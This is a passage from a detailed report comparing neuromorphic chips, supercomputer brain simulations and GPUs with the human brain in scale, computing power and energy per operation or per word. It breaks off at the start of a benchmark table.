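Western Sydney University based its brain-scale claim for DeepSouth on a planned speed of 228 trillion synaptic operations a second, which it said rivals the brain. This is true if the brain has 10^14 synapses and each receives about two spikes a second, but at Mead's rate of ten, the brain would perform at least four times as many operations as DeepSouth. Hala Point is already faster than DeepSouth was meant to be, at 380 trillion operations a second on Intel's figures, although it has about a thousandth as many synapses as a brain. It reaches that speed by using each weight up to 3,000 times a second. A machine can therefore match the brain's rate of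 synaptic events with far too few synapses to hold the brain's network.

Analogue machines are far smaller. EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for neuroscience, reports that researchers envisage linking at least 120 BrainScaleS-2 chips. Together, the chips would provide about 61,000 neurons and 15 million synapses, fewer of both than a single Loihi 2 chip has.

### More neurons, but hardly more synapses

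Hala Point has more than eleven times as many neurons as Pohoiki Springs but only about 30% more synapses. At full capacity, Pohoiki Springs had about 1,000 synapses per neuron, Hala Point has 111, and Darwin Monkey has about 50. A human neuron has 1,200 to 12,000. Much of the growth in neuron counts has come from dividing a similar amount of synapse memory among more neurons.

Comparisons with animals don't show how synapses limit the size of these machines. Intel likens Hala Point's neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex, and Zhejiang University says Darwin Monkey approaches a macaque's brain. If each neuron in Hala Point had 1,200 synapses, the machine would have room for only about 107 million neurons, one eight-hundredth of the number in a human brain.

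It's also unclear how much useful work these machines do at full size. Intel rates Hala Point at 20 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second when it runs an ordinary deep network. The test network had 14,784 layers and received random noise as input, so the test measured capacity, not the ability to solve a problem. Intel had removed 90% of the connections, and only 10% of the neurons were active. Even if each of the 380 trillion synaptic operations per second counts as a multiplication and an addition, the total is less than 1 quadrillion operations a second, so Intel's figure of 20 quadrillion must include operations the chips skipped.

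At Sandia, lead researcher Craig Vineyard said his team was still developing algorithms that could use such a large system efficiently, since none had existed before. His colleague Brad Aimone said researchers had long been limited to small algorithms because neuromorphic hardware was new, and he expected its advantages to be clearest at brain-like scales. He may be right, but his prediction concerns software that has yet to be written. Zhejiang University reports that Darwin Monkey runs a brain-inspired version of the DeepSeek language model and simulates the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques. The university gives no speed or accuracy figures for either, so readers cannot judge how well they work.

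### How many Hala Points would make a brain?

One can roughly estimate the size of a brain-scale neuromorphic machine by counting how many Hala Point systems would match the brain's number of neurons or synapses. Each system has 128 billion synapses, so matching the brain's 10^14 would take about 780 of them, each with 1,152 chips and a maximum power of 2.6 kilowatts.

| What the machine has to match | Hala Point units | Loihi 2 chips | Maximum power | Full racks, at seven units each |
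|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 billion neurons | 75 | 86,000 | 0.2 MW | 11 |
| 10^14 synapses | 780 | 900,000 | 2 MW | 112 |
| 10^15 synapses | 7,800 | 9 million | 20 MW | 1,100 |

The machine must have as many neurons and synapses as the brain, so its size depends on the synapses, which require more hardware. They require ten times as much as the neurons on the lowest estimate of the brain's synapses, and a hundred times as much on the highest. The Next Platform did a similar calculation using only neurons and got 25 racks and 226 kilowatts, or 11,310 times the brain's power. Counting synapses raises that multiple to between 100,000 and a million.

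Even 900,000 chips may be too few, because Loihi 2 reaches its maximum synapse count only with tiny or reused weights. Hala Point has about 18 gigabytes of synapse memory in total, comparable to a laptop's memory. If each of 10^14 synapses had its own 8-bit weight, the weights alone would take 100 terabytes. Storing them would require about 5,400 Hala Points, containing over 6 million chips and drawing up to 14 megawatts. The chips would also need memory to record which neuron each synapse connects to.

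Multiplying the number of units also leaves out the limits on communication between chips. Within Hala Point, the links between cores can carry 3.5 petabytes a second in total, while the links between chips can carry 5 terabytes, 700 times less. If each of 86 billion neurons fired ten times a second and sent a 4-byte packet to 100 other chips each time, the packets would amount to about 340 terabytes a second. The links between chips in 780 units can carry 3,900 terabytes a second. But packets going to distant chips have to pass through others on the way, and if each packet crossed 20 links on average, the traffic would rise to almost 7,000 terabytes a second, more than the links could carry. Routers that copy a packet only where its paths divide, as SpiNNaker's do, would reduce the load. So would placing strongly connected neurons on the same chip.

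The units would also need cooling, a way to handle failed chips, and links to one another, which a single Hala Point doesn't have. On the other hand, 2,600 watts is a maximum, and a network whose neurons fire as rarely as a brain's would probably use less. The estimates in the table are useful for orders of magnitude, but not for designing a machine.

### Brain-scale simulations on ordinary supercomputers

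Conventional supercomputers have far more memory than neuromorphic machines, and researchers have used them to run spiking networks with as many synapses as the low estimate for a human brain. IBM did this first, simulating 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, a Livermore supercomputer with 1.5 petabytes of memory (Modha 2012, *10^14*). The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than biological real time, so one second of activity took about 26 minutes.

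IBM simulated its planned TrueNorth hardware, with 2 billion of the chip's cores wired together in a pattern inspired by a monkey brain. The team reduced neurons and synapses to mathematical abstractions to get the most function from the least hardware, and Modha said the result was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain.

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), from Fudan University in Shanghai, followed biology more closely. It simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, using brain scans to set the number of neurons in each small block of tissue and the probability of connections between blocks. One second of biological time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times. Extending this trend suggests that about 50 of the 65 seconds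 would remain if no neurons fired, because the GPUs update every neuron at every step, which event-driven chips aim to avoid.

As with Hala Point, memory limited the size of the network. Each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory and could hold at most 61.3 million neurons with their connections. Realistic wiring also slowed the simulation. When Lu and colleagues replaced it with an artificial layout in which each block of tissue connected to only two neighbours, the simulation ran much faster with the same number of neurons.

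The largest simulation based on scans of human brains seems to be the one in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 of the LineShine machine's 22,680 nodes. The paper reports about 48 minutes of computing time but not how much biological time this covered, so the slowdown is unknown. It doesn't give the power either. LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts on the Linpack test, and a proportional share for these nodes would be about 34 megawatts.

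A team using Germany's JUPITER is preparing a simulation of the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Futurism reports that the researchers had shown their program could scale to this size but had not yet run the full simulation.

| Simulation | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Computing time per biological second | Power, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
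| IBM, 2012 (Modha) | Sequoia, 1.6 million processor cores | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 s | — |
| Fudan, 2023 (Lu and colleagues) | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 s | — |
| CerebroSim, 2026 (Feng and colleagues) | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | not stated | about 34 MW (estimate) |
| Cortex model, planned (Futurism) | JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | not yet run in full | 15.8 MW for the whole machine on Linpack |

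CerebroSim illustrates how poorly a spiking network suits a conventional computer. It sustained 24.44 x 10^15 operations a second, about 1% of its nodes' theoretical peak. This is close to LineShine's score on HPCG, the benchmark that fetches data often. The processors spend most of their time waiting for weights scattered across memory. Messages between nodes also average only 357 bytes, while the links need packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes to reach full speed.

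Feng and colleagues reduced the communication problem by bundling messages travelling in the same direction. They also sent spikes across the network while the processors were busy with other work, which was possible because a spike might not be due at its target for another 50 steps. Together, these changes made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication software. Some of these methods might help a large neuromorphic machine, which would have to send spikes just as far. In CerebroSim, the average process (one of about 295,000 copies of the program running in parallel) had to send spikes to 19,000 others.

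To save memory, the program can regenerate a neuron's synapses each time it fires instead of storing them. It feeds the neuron's identity and a few other numbers into a random-number generator, which produces the same targets, weights and delays every time. In a test on 144 nodes, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo ‘Almost-Unlimited Size’ Brain Simulations Using GPUs* describes how a University of Sussex team had already used the method to fit a model of a monkey's visual cortex, with 24.2 billion weights, on one desktop GPU. The method works only if the weights are random and never change, because a synapse that had learned something would have to be stored in memory.

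### Why none of them is a working brain

Feng and colleagues drew CerebroSim's weights at random from a bell curve and kept them fixed. They left out learning because too little is known about how synapses change across the whole brain. Their published results show firing patterns for 5,638 neurons in a touch-sensing area of the cortex, in healthy and epileptic versions. The simulation doesn't perform perception, memory or decision-making, and they acknowledge that its output doesn't match the signals from brain scanners well.

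Lu and colleagues compared their model with a person evaluating images. The model's activity correlated with the person's brain scans at just over 0.65, but the researchers had adjusted the model to follow such scans, using a smaller version with 0.2 billion neurons. A scan also averages over huge numbers of neurons, so many different networks could produce the same signal. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the model's individual neurons behaved like the person's.

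The neurons are also very simple. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a 2025 simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which modelled nearly 10 million neurons in much greater biological detail. Feng and colleagues put its size at 9 million neurons on 145,728 nodes, or about 62 neurons per node. CerebroSim had nearly 5 million per node. The nodes differ in speed, but most of that gap comes from how much detail the programs include for each neuron. Nobody knows how much detail a simulation needs to behave like a brain.

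Faster hardware would not supply the missing data. Feng and colleagues note that no recording method yet captures individual spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity at the same time. Markus Diesmann, of the JUPITER team, argues that brain-sized models are still worth running because large networks can do things that small ones can't. But Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex said, "We can't actually build brains," and he does not regard a brain-sized simulation as a simulation of a brain.

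## How wide is the energy gap between a brain and conventional processors?

LineShine, the fastest supercomputer, draws about two million times as much power as a human brain. Efficiency also depends on how much work each does, but nobody has counted the operations a brain performs or settled what should count as one. Published estimates put ordinary processors anywhere from nearly 30 times more efficient than a brain to a million times less efficient.

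### How much computing would match a brain?

A brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so researchers usually ask how much of it a computer would have to do to perform the same tasks. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith investigated this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. All four methods assume that the right software already exists.

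The "mechanistic" method adds up the arithmetic needed to model neurons and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what they accomplish. Carlsmith found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. Simple assumptions give the same range. The low end follows from 10^14 synapses each receiving a spike every ten seconds, with one operation per spike. The high end follows from 10^15 synapses each receiving one spike a second, with 100 operations per spike to leave room for learning and for the more complicated things neurons do with their inputs.

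Other kinds of signalling could raise the total. Glial cells, which support neurons and may process some information, are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each took as much computing as a neuron, the total would only double. Electrical synapses, where current flows directly between cells, could add more. A simulation might have to update them every millisecond, rather than about once a second like an ordinary synapse, and they would then dominate the total unless they were about a thousand times rarer. Carlsmith guessed that they would add little, mainly because experts seem to consider their role minor.

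The "functional" method takes the computing power that existing software needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. For example, if a program needed 10^13 FLOP/s to replace 1% of the brain, the whole brain would need 10^15. Carlsmith gave this method less weight because researchers have mostly applied it to the retina, which may not resemble the rest of the brain, and to the visual cortex, whose job they don't fully understand. He took the visual cortex estimates as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't far too low. Some detailed models of retinal neurons give higher estimates, but he trusted those even less.

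The "limit" method uses the Landauer limit, the minimum energy dissipated in erasing one bit, to cap the computing power needed to match the brain. At about 3 x 10^-21 joules per bit, the brain's 20 watts would allow at most 7 x 10^21 erasures a second. If each operation corresponded to at least one erased bit, a computer would need no more than 7 x 10^21 FLOP/s. The "communication" method uses the amount of information the brain moves around, but Carlsmith discussed it only briefly and had not checked its estimates.

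He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough, and put less than a 10% chance on more than 10^21 being needed. These are personal judgements by someone with a background in philosophy, and he warned that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures. It is also easier to show that an amount of computing is enough than to show that no cleverer program could manage with less.

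AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's internal communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputer benchmark that measures how fast a machine follows the links in a huge random network. It treats synapses as the links and multiplies 1.8 to 3.2 x 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 1.8 x 10^13 to 6.4 x 10^14 TEPS. The estimate covers only messages between neurons, not processing inside them, so it is a lower bound on what a simulation would have to do.

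The estimate is well below the 10^15 to 10^16 synaptic events a second implied by Mead's figure of ten spikes a second, but that figure now looks too high. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses an average of 0.7 spikes a second, which gives 7 x 10^13 to 7 x 10^14 events a second for the usual range of synapse counts. On those figures, the speed planned for DeepSouth would indeed rival a brain's.

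Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, present much higher figures of 1.72 x 10^18 and 6.24 x 10^18 FLOP/s as maximums. They simulated small groups of neurons arranged in spheres and found that the groups could settle into long, repeating patterns of activity. They proposed that the brain stores and processes information in such patterns, and converted this activity into floating-point operations in two ways. One counts each spike as several operations, and the other depends on how much memory the brain could work on in a second.

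Ma and Guo's most exhaustive simulation had five neurons, so their result depends heavily on whether the brain's 86 billion neurons are organized as they propose. They present their proposal only as a possible account of how the brain works, and they concede that FLOP/s is the wrong unit for it. They argue that their figure is reasonable because it would put the brain close to the Landauer limit, but closeness to the limit shows at most that the figure is physically possible.

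Simulating the brain in more detail could take far more computing than any of these estimates. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, cite a calculation that mimicking a human brain would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. The calculation used energy figures from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in realistic biological detail. Carlsmith estimated the computing needed to match the brain's performance, which may not require most of that detail. Chiel and colleagues doubt that anyone can state the brain's efficiency in watts per FLOP/s until researchers define a biological equivalent of the floating-point operation.

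### An exaflop on 20 watts?

The popular claim that a brain does an exaflop on 20 watts dates back to at least 2023. Advait Madhavan, a research scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, made it in NIST's *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*. IFLScience's *The human brain runs on 20 watts of power* and a blog post, Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Our brains run on 20 watts of power* (2026), later quoted him. The blog post includes his comparison with Frontier, an American exascale machine that he said needs 20 megawatts, a million times as much power.

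Madhavan's figure of 10^18 is ten times the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range and a thousand times his central figure. Counting synapses gives 10^18 only if all the values chosen are high, such as 10^15 synapses, ten spikes a second and 100 operations per spike. Ma and Guo's maximums also reach it, but they depend on an untested theory. Madhavan's figure could be right, but the evidence for it is weak, and it is closer to a high-end guess than a measurement.

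Choosing 10^18 also makes the comparison with Frontier look simpler than it is. If a brain matches Frontier's 10^18 operations a second on a millionth of the power, it is a million times more efficient. At 10^15 operations a second, its advantage falls to a thousand. Frontier's operations also use 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than a synapse seems to be.

### Energy per operation

Dividing 20 watts by 10^15 operations a second gives 20 femtojoules per operation, where a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules. At 10^18 operations a second, the figure is 20 attojoules, a thousand times less. The same division works for computers:

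| Hardware | Arithmetic | Power | Operations per second | Femtojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 64-bit, measured | 42.2 MW | 2.2 x 10^18 | 19,200 |
| El Capitan | 64-bit, measured | 29.7 MW | 1.8 x 10^18 | 16,400 |
| KAIROS | 64-bit, measured | 0.042 MW | 3.0 x 10^15 | 13,600 |
| El Capitan | mixed precision, measured | 29.7 MW (assumed) | 1.67 x 10^19 | 1,800 |
| Vera Rubin data centre | 16-bit, rated | 100 MW | 1.6 x 10^20 | 625 |
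| Vera Rubin data centre | 8-bit, rated | 100 MW | 7 x 10^20 | 143 |
| Vera Rubin data centre | 4-bit, rated | 100 MW | 1.4 x 10^21 | 71 |

The supercomputer speeds come from TOP500. The ten leading machines stayed the same in the November list (TOP500, 2026). KAIROS, a small French machine, led the June ranking by energy efficiency. The mixed-precision row is based on a version of the Linpack test that allows less precise arithmetic, on the assumption that El Capitan draws the same power for both versions.

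The bottom three rows use NVIDIA's ratings for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. The GPU itself draws roughly 1.8 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, and the rest presumably goes to other chips, networking and cooling. Counting only the GPU's own power, a 4-bit operation takes about 51 femtojoules.

AI chips are more efficient only at some kinds of arithmetic. NVIDIA rates one Rubin GPU at 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second but only 33 trillion 64-bit ones. At 1.8 kilowatts, the GPU uses about 55,000 femtojoules per 64-bit operation, more than three times as much as El Capitan. It can also build 64-bit results from less precise arithmetic, which raises its rated 64-bit speed to 200 trillion operations a second and lowers the energy to 9,000 femtojoules per operation.

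The next table shows each machine's energy per operation divided by the brain's. A figure of 100 means the machine uses 100 times as much energy as the brain, and a figure below 1 means it is more efficient.

| | Brain at 10^13 per second | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^17 | Brain at 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine, 64-bit | 10 | 960 | 96,000 | 960,000 |
| El Capitan, 64-bit | 8 | 820 | 82,000 | 820,000 |
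| Vera Rubin, 16-bit | 0.3 | 31 | 3,100 | 31,000 |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 0.07 | 7 | 710 | 7,100 |
| Vera Rubin, 4-bit | 0.04 | 4 | 360 | 3,600 |

The size of the gap depends more on the estimate of the brain's computing power than on the choice of hardware. Going from El Capitan's 64-bit arithmetic to Vera Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic narrows the gap 230-fold, while going from the lowest brain estimate to the highest widens it 100,000-fold.

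Low precision is probably the fairer choice. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that a synapse's strength carries about 4.7 bits of information, and developers can run large language models with 4-bit weights. With Carlsmith's central figure, the gap is then only a factor of about 4 to 7. But NVIDIA's ratings apply only when every arithmetic circuit is busy, which rarely happens. The CerebroSim brain simulation, whose processors spent most of their time waiting for data, used an estimated 1.4 million femtojoules per operation, 70,000 times the brain's 20 femtojoules.

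Counting operations also leaves out memory. Carlsmith assumed that a computer would have enough memory and could move data fast enough, but warned that these are often the real bottlenecks. Olin-Ammentorp estimates the brain's long-term storage at 59 to 590 terabytes, based on 4.7 bits per synapse and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. A Rubin GPU has 0.288 terabytes of fast memory. At Carlsmith's central estimate, one Rubin GPU could do the arithmetic for 35 brains, but storing the synapses of a single brain would take at least 205 GPUs. At 2.5 kilowatts each, they would draw about 0.5 megawatts, or 26,000 times a brain's power. The high storage estimate raises this to about 5 megawatts, or 260,000 times a brain's power.

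Slower kinds of memory could store the same information using less power. A machine with a person's abilities might also need to store much less information, since a language model with a trillion 4-bit weights takes up only half a terabyte. But if a machine needs brain-scale storage, memory is a much bigger obstacle than arithmetic.

Olin-Ammentorp also compares synaptic operations without converting them to FLOP/s. His estimate of 7 x 10^13 to 7 x 10^14 synaptic events a second on 20 watts works out to 3.5 to 35 trillion events per second per watt. In a survey of 170 AI accelerators, most fell below the lower figure, though some that use 4- or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded it. He suggested the gap might disappear within a decade. The Vera Rubin site is rated at 14 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt. Chipmakers usually count a multiplication and an addition as two operations,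 so this equals about 7 trillion weights processed per second per watt, which is already within the brain's range. However, a GPU running a dense network uses many of those operations on inputs that contribute little.

### Energy per word

Olin-Ammentorp argues that comparing power draw is unfair to computers because it leaves out how much they produce. A GPU draws far more power than a brain but can serve many people at once. He proposes comparing the energy each uses to do the same work. He measures that work in words because so much paid work consists of explaining, summarizing or translating information.

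People converse at about 200 words a minute. A brain uses 20 joules a second, or 1,200 joules a minute, so each word takes 6 joules. Each word would take 12 joules at 100 words a minute and 4 joules at 300. Language models produce tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Olin-Ammentorp assumes two tokens per word. A model therefore matches the brain at 200 words a minute if it uses 3 joules per token. Using public measurements of 12 language models on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 GPUs, he found that the models used distinctly less energy per word than people do.

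Newer hardware should lower the energy further. NVIDIA's 2026 projections for Vera Rubin, running the Kimi K2 Thinking model, are plotted in millions of tokens per second per megawatt. One million tokens per second per megawatt is 1 joule per token, or 2 joules per word. These are the manufacturer's projections, and the output per megawatt depends on how quickly each user wants a reply.

The trade-off between energy and waiting time matters because the low figures depend on batching, in which a GPU answers many requests together. It has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token, but it can use the same weights for everyone in the batch. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token as roughly

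E(b) = (m × b + k) / b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy of loading the weights once, and m is the extra energy for each request. Suppose k is 12 joules and m is 0.3. With 40 requests, each token takes 0.6 joules and each word 1.2, a fifth of the brain's figure. With one request, each token takes 12.3 joules and each word nearly 25, four times the brain's figure. A chatbot company with thousands of customers can fill its batches. A robot that must react to its own surroundings can't, and neither can a brain, which manages 6 joules per word without batching.

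### Is a word a fair unit of work?

The 6 joules include everything else the brain does while a person talks, such as seeing, hearing and controlling the body. Olin-Ammentorp includes these activities because a brain can't switch them off. This is reasonable for estimating the energy of running a brain, but it overstates the energy used for language. If only a tenth of the brain's power went into producing words, each word would take 0.6 joules, and a language model would have to get below 0.3 joules per token to match it.

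A brain can't work without a body. A whole person uses about 100 watts, which raises the energy per word to 30 joules, not counting the energy used to grow food or heat an office. Whether to include the body's energy depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone choosing between a person and a language model for a task saves very little energy by choosing the model, because the person still eats and keeps warm. An engineer who wants to know how efficient a thinking machine could be should use the brain's 20 watts.

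Training energy is harder to compare. Olin-Ammentorp bases his estimate of human learning energy on the body's 100 watts, because people use their whole bodies to learn about the world. Over 25 years, that is about 22 megawatt-hours, which he equates to training a language model with 10 billion weights. Larger models take up to thousands of megawatt-hours, many times more than a person.

A developer can copy a trained model, however, and spread its training energy over everyone who uses it. A model that took a billion watt-hours to train would add 3.6 joules to each word after producing a trillion words. A person who talked without pause for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, for 40 years would produce about a billion words, so 25 years of upbringing would add about 80 joules to each. By this measure, a model takes less energy to train per word than a person only if it is widely used. Both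 figures leave out the energy that went into the evolution of the brain and into writing the text that the model learned from.

Brains have a clearer advantage in learning from new experience. A person can hear a fact once and use it immediately, while developers generally have to run a compute-intensive training process to change a model's weights. Olin-Ammentorp points out that there is no efficient method yet for choosing which of a large language model's weights to update from new experience. His per-word comparison doesn't account for this difference, because it compares a brain that is still learning with a model whose training has ended.

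Words also differ in quality, and a sentence from a radiologist may be more useful than a page of errors. A language model may generate many tokens that never appear in its answer. NVIDIA estimates that agentic systems, which carry out tasks in many steps, use up to 15 times as many tokens as traditional AI applications. A model that needs 15 times as many tokens must use only 0.2 joules per token to match 6 joules per finished word.

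People also think before they write, so measuring them by their speech overstates their efficiency at most paid work. Suppose someone spends five hours on a 1,000-word report. Their brain uses 360,000 joules, or 360 per word. A model that generates 30,000 tokens to produce the same report, at 1 joule each, uses 30,000 joules. If a person then spends an hour checking the report, the total rises to 102,000 joules, less than a third of the energy used to write it unaided. If the person has to start the report again, using the model saves no energy.

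The brain has probably lost its efficiency advantage on language tasks that models do well, at least in data centres that can fill their batches. Olin-Ammentorp concludes that neuromorphic engineers should put less effort into reducing the energy used by multiplications, which chip companies are already working hard on, and more into dense memory and continuous learning. This fits the calculation for Rubin GPUs, where storing a brain's synapses took at least 7,000 times as much hardware as doing its arithmetic, based on Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation.

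### Where the brain's energy goes

Neurons use most of the brain's energy. Carlsmith cites an estimate that they account for 96% of energy use in the cortex's grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, and 68% in white matter, which contains long-distance fibres. Neurons pump sodium out and potassium in to maintain the voltage that lets them respond quickly to a signal. Even a silent neuron uses energy this way, much as a chip's memory draws power while holding unused weights. When a signal arrives, ions flow back across the membrane and the pumps have to restore the balance.

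The energy the brain uses for communication is hard to separate from the energy it uses for computation. Using a 2003 study by Lennie, AI Impacts attributes about 40% of the brain's energy to spikes and resting voltages. About 30% of the energy in spikes goes to axons, the fibres that carry them to other neurons, and AI Impacts suspects that axons take a larger share of the energy for resting voltages. It concludes that communication uses at least 10% of the brain's energy, or 2 watts, and possibly much more. Ma and Guo, citing the same study, give 3 watts for communication and computation together.

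It is fairer to count the brain's upkeep as well as those 3 watts, because the Vera Rubin figures include the data centre's supporting equipment. Counting only the 3 watts would lower the brain's energy use at 10^15 operations a second from 20 femtojoules per operation to 3, and make its advantage over a computer nearly seven times as large.

Communication and computation are also hard to separate in a brain. Chiel and colleagues list activity at synapses among the largest uses of energy in neurons. A synapse carries a signal to the next neuron, which is communication, but it also adjusts the signal's strength, which is equivalent to multiplying by a weight. In many computers, the largest use of energy is fetching weights from a separate memory. A brain has no exact equivalent because it never does this.

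The brain limits the energy it uses for communication mainly by communicating rarely. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, a typical neuron has about 6,000 synapses and receives 4,200 signals a second, but fires only once every 1.4 seconds. Across 86 billion neurons, that makes about 60 billion spikes a second. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this rate gives 0.33 billionths of a joule per spike, including all synaptic activity and upkeep. Chiel and colleagues explain that neurons could fire much faster, but the energy required favours low rates.

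Sparse wiring also saves energy. In a dense artificial network, where every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next, doubling the number of neurons in each layer quadruples the number of weights. Chiel and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which the energy use of GPUs and similar chips grows with the square of the number of neurons, while a brain's grows linearly. This is largely because each biological neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. A digital chip could gain the same advantage from a sparse network if skipping the missing connections saved more energy than locating the remaining ones used.

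## Do neuromorphic chips beat GPUs on measured tasks?

On some tasks, neuromorphic chips use thousands of times less energy than GPUs. The largest differences occur when small networks in which few neurons fire are compared with GPU programs that spend most of their time on overhead. On a larger network with well-tuned software, GPUs and other AI chips have matched or beaten neuromorphic machines. The result depends on the task, the computer used for comparison and its software, the number of inputs processed together, and how much of the equipment the energy figure covers.

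### Simulating a square millimetre of cortex

The best-documented comparison uses a 2014 model of the circuit beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface. The model has about 77,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 300 million synapses, and advances in 0.1-millisecond steps. Researchers report how fast it runs relative to biological real time and how much energy it uses per synaptic event. They calculate the energy figure by dividing the energy used while the simulation runs by the number of times a spike reaches a synapse. Ten seconds of activity involve about 9.6 billion of these events, according to Senk, Kurth and colleagues in *Constructive community race* (2025), a review of attempts to run the model.

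In 2018 GPUs were clearly ahead. *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* (Knight and Nowotny, 2018) reported that an NVIDIA Tesla V100 ran the model at about half of real-time speed, while SpiNNaker ran it at a twentieth. The Jetson TX2, a small 15-watt GPU module, used 0.30 microjoules per synaptic event, measured at the mains socket. The paper's figure for SpiNNaker was 5.9 microjoules, although Senk and colleagues later put it at 4.4. Preparing the model and loading it onto SpiNNaker took about ten hours.

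SpiNNaker's designers had planned for steps of 1 millisecond and sparser wiring. *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (2019) describes how the team that ran the model handled the shorter steps by putting only 80 neurons on each core and slowing the machine down 20-fold. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, who wrote the paper, then divided the synapse work differently and reached real time on the same kind of chip with about a seventh of the energy per event, so much of the GPUs' lead in 2018 had come from software.

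Newer hardware has improved on all these results. The rows below come from Senk and colleagues, except the last two, which come from *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026).

| Year | Hardware | Speed (real time = 1) | Microjoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 0.05 | 4.4 |
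| 2018 | Tesla V100 GPU | 0.5 | 0.47 (estimate) |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2022 | Two servers with ordinary processors | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| 2023 | RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 20 | 0.048 |
| 2024 | One Agilex 7 FPGA | 1.3 | 0.021, or 0.009 for the chip's fabric alone |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 | 0.013 (chips only) |

The IPU, a commercial AI chip with no spiking circuits, holds the current speed record. It resembles a neuromorphic chip mainly in that each core has its own fast memory. Schöfmann and colleagues arranged the cores in a grid, with each core holding the synapses from one group of sending neurons to one group of receiving neurons. At every step, the cores update all their neurons, gather the spikes from each sending group into a list, and pass the list to the cores holding that group's synapses. Those cores then look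 up the weights and add them to the receiving neurons' inputs.

Using eight IPUs instead of four lowered the speed from 22.7 to 15.6 times real time. Each neuron needs so little arithmetic that spreading the work over more chips saved less time than the extra communication added. Extrapolating from one chip may therefore overestimate the speed of a brain-scale machine.

The IPU's lead in energy is less certain than its lead in speed. Its energy figure covers only the chips, while neuroAIx's includes external memory and other board components. The systems also use different manufacturing processes, including a 28-nanometre process for neuroAIx's FPGAs and a 130-nanometre one for SpiNNaker's chips. Senk and colleagues found that the speed of ordinary processors and GPUs on this model has risen roughly with the square of the reduction in process size. SpiNNaker needed hundreds of chips to match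 or beat the V100's speed, but its transistors were about ten times larger, so its architecture may have been better than the raw results suggest.

Analogue hardware is harder to compare. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) claims the most synaptic events per second for a network of this complexity, using BrainScaleS-1, which fills a silicon wafer with analogue circuits. But this claim is for a network with the same structure as the model, and Senk and colleagues list no speed or energy result for BrainScaleS on the full model. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the later BrainScaleS-2 would need over 2,000 chips to hold all the model's synapses.

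The benchmark also allows shortcuts. According to Senk and colleagues, giving every synapse between two populations of neurons the same weight doesn't change the measured statistics, and a program can regenerate the connections instead of storing them, as CerebroSim does. Neither shortcut would work for a network that learns, and Senk and colleagues ask researchers to declare any they use.

Even the best of these machines is far less efficient than a brain. By Olin-Ammentorp's figures, a brain uses 0.03 to 0.3 trillionths of a joule per synaptic event. The IPUs use roughly 46,000 to 460,000 times as much. They draw about 290 watts to simulate one square millimetre of cortex, but run at 22.7 times a brain's speed.

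### Thousandfold savings on small networks

Neuromorphic chips have shown much larger advantages in studies of smaller networks. For *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Nourse and Quinn (2026) built a network that could help a robot produce rhythmic movements such as walking. Its main neurons form a ring, with only one active at a time. Other neurons move the activity from one to the next, and the firing rate of a final group sets the size of the movement. The researchers ran the network for 150 steps on a single SpiNNaker 2 chip, an RTX 4070 GPU and an old four-core Intel processor.

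| | SpiNNaker 2 | Intel processor | GPU |
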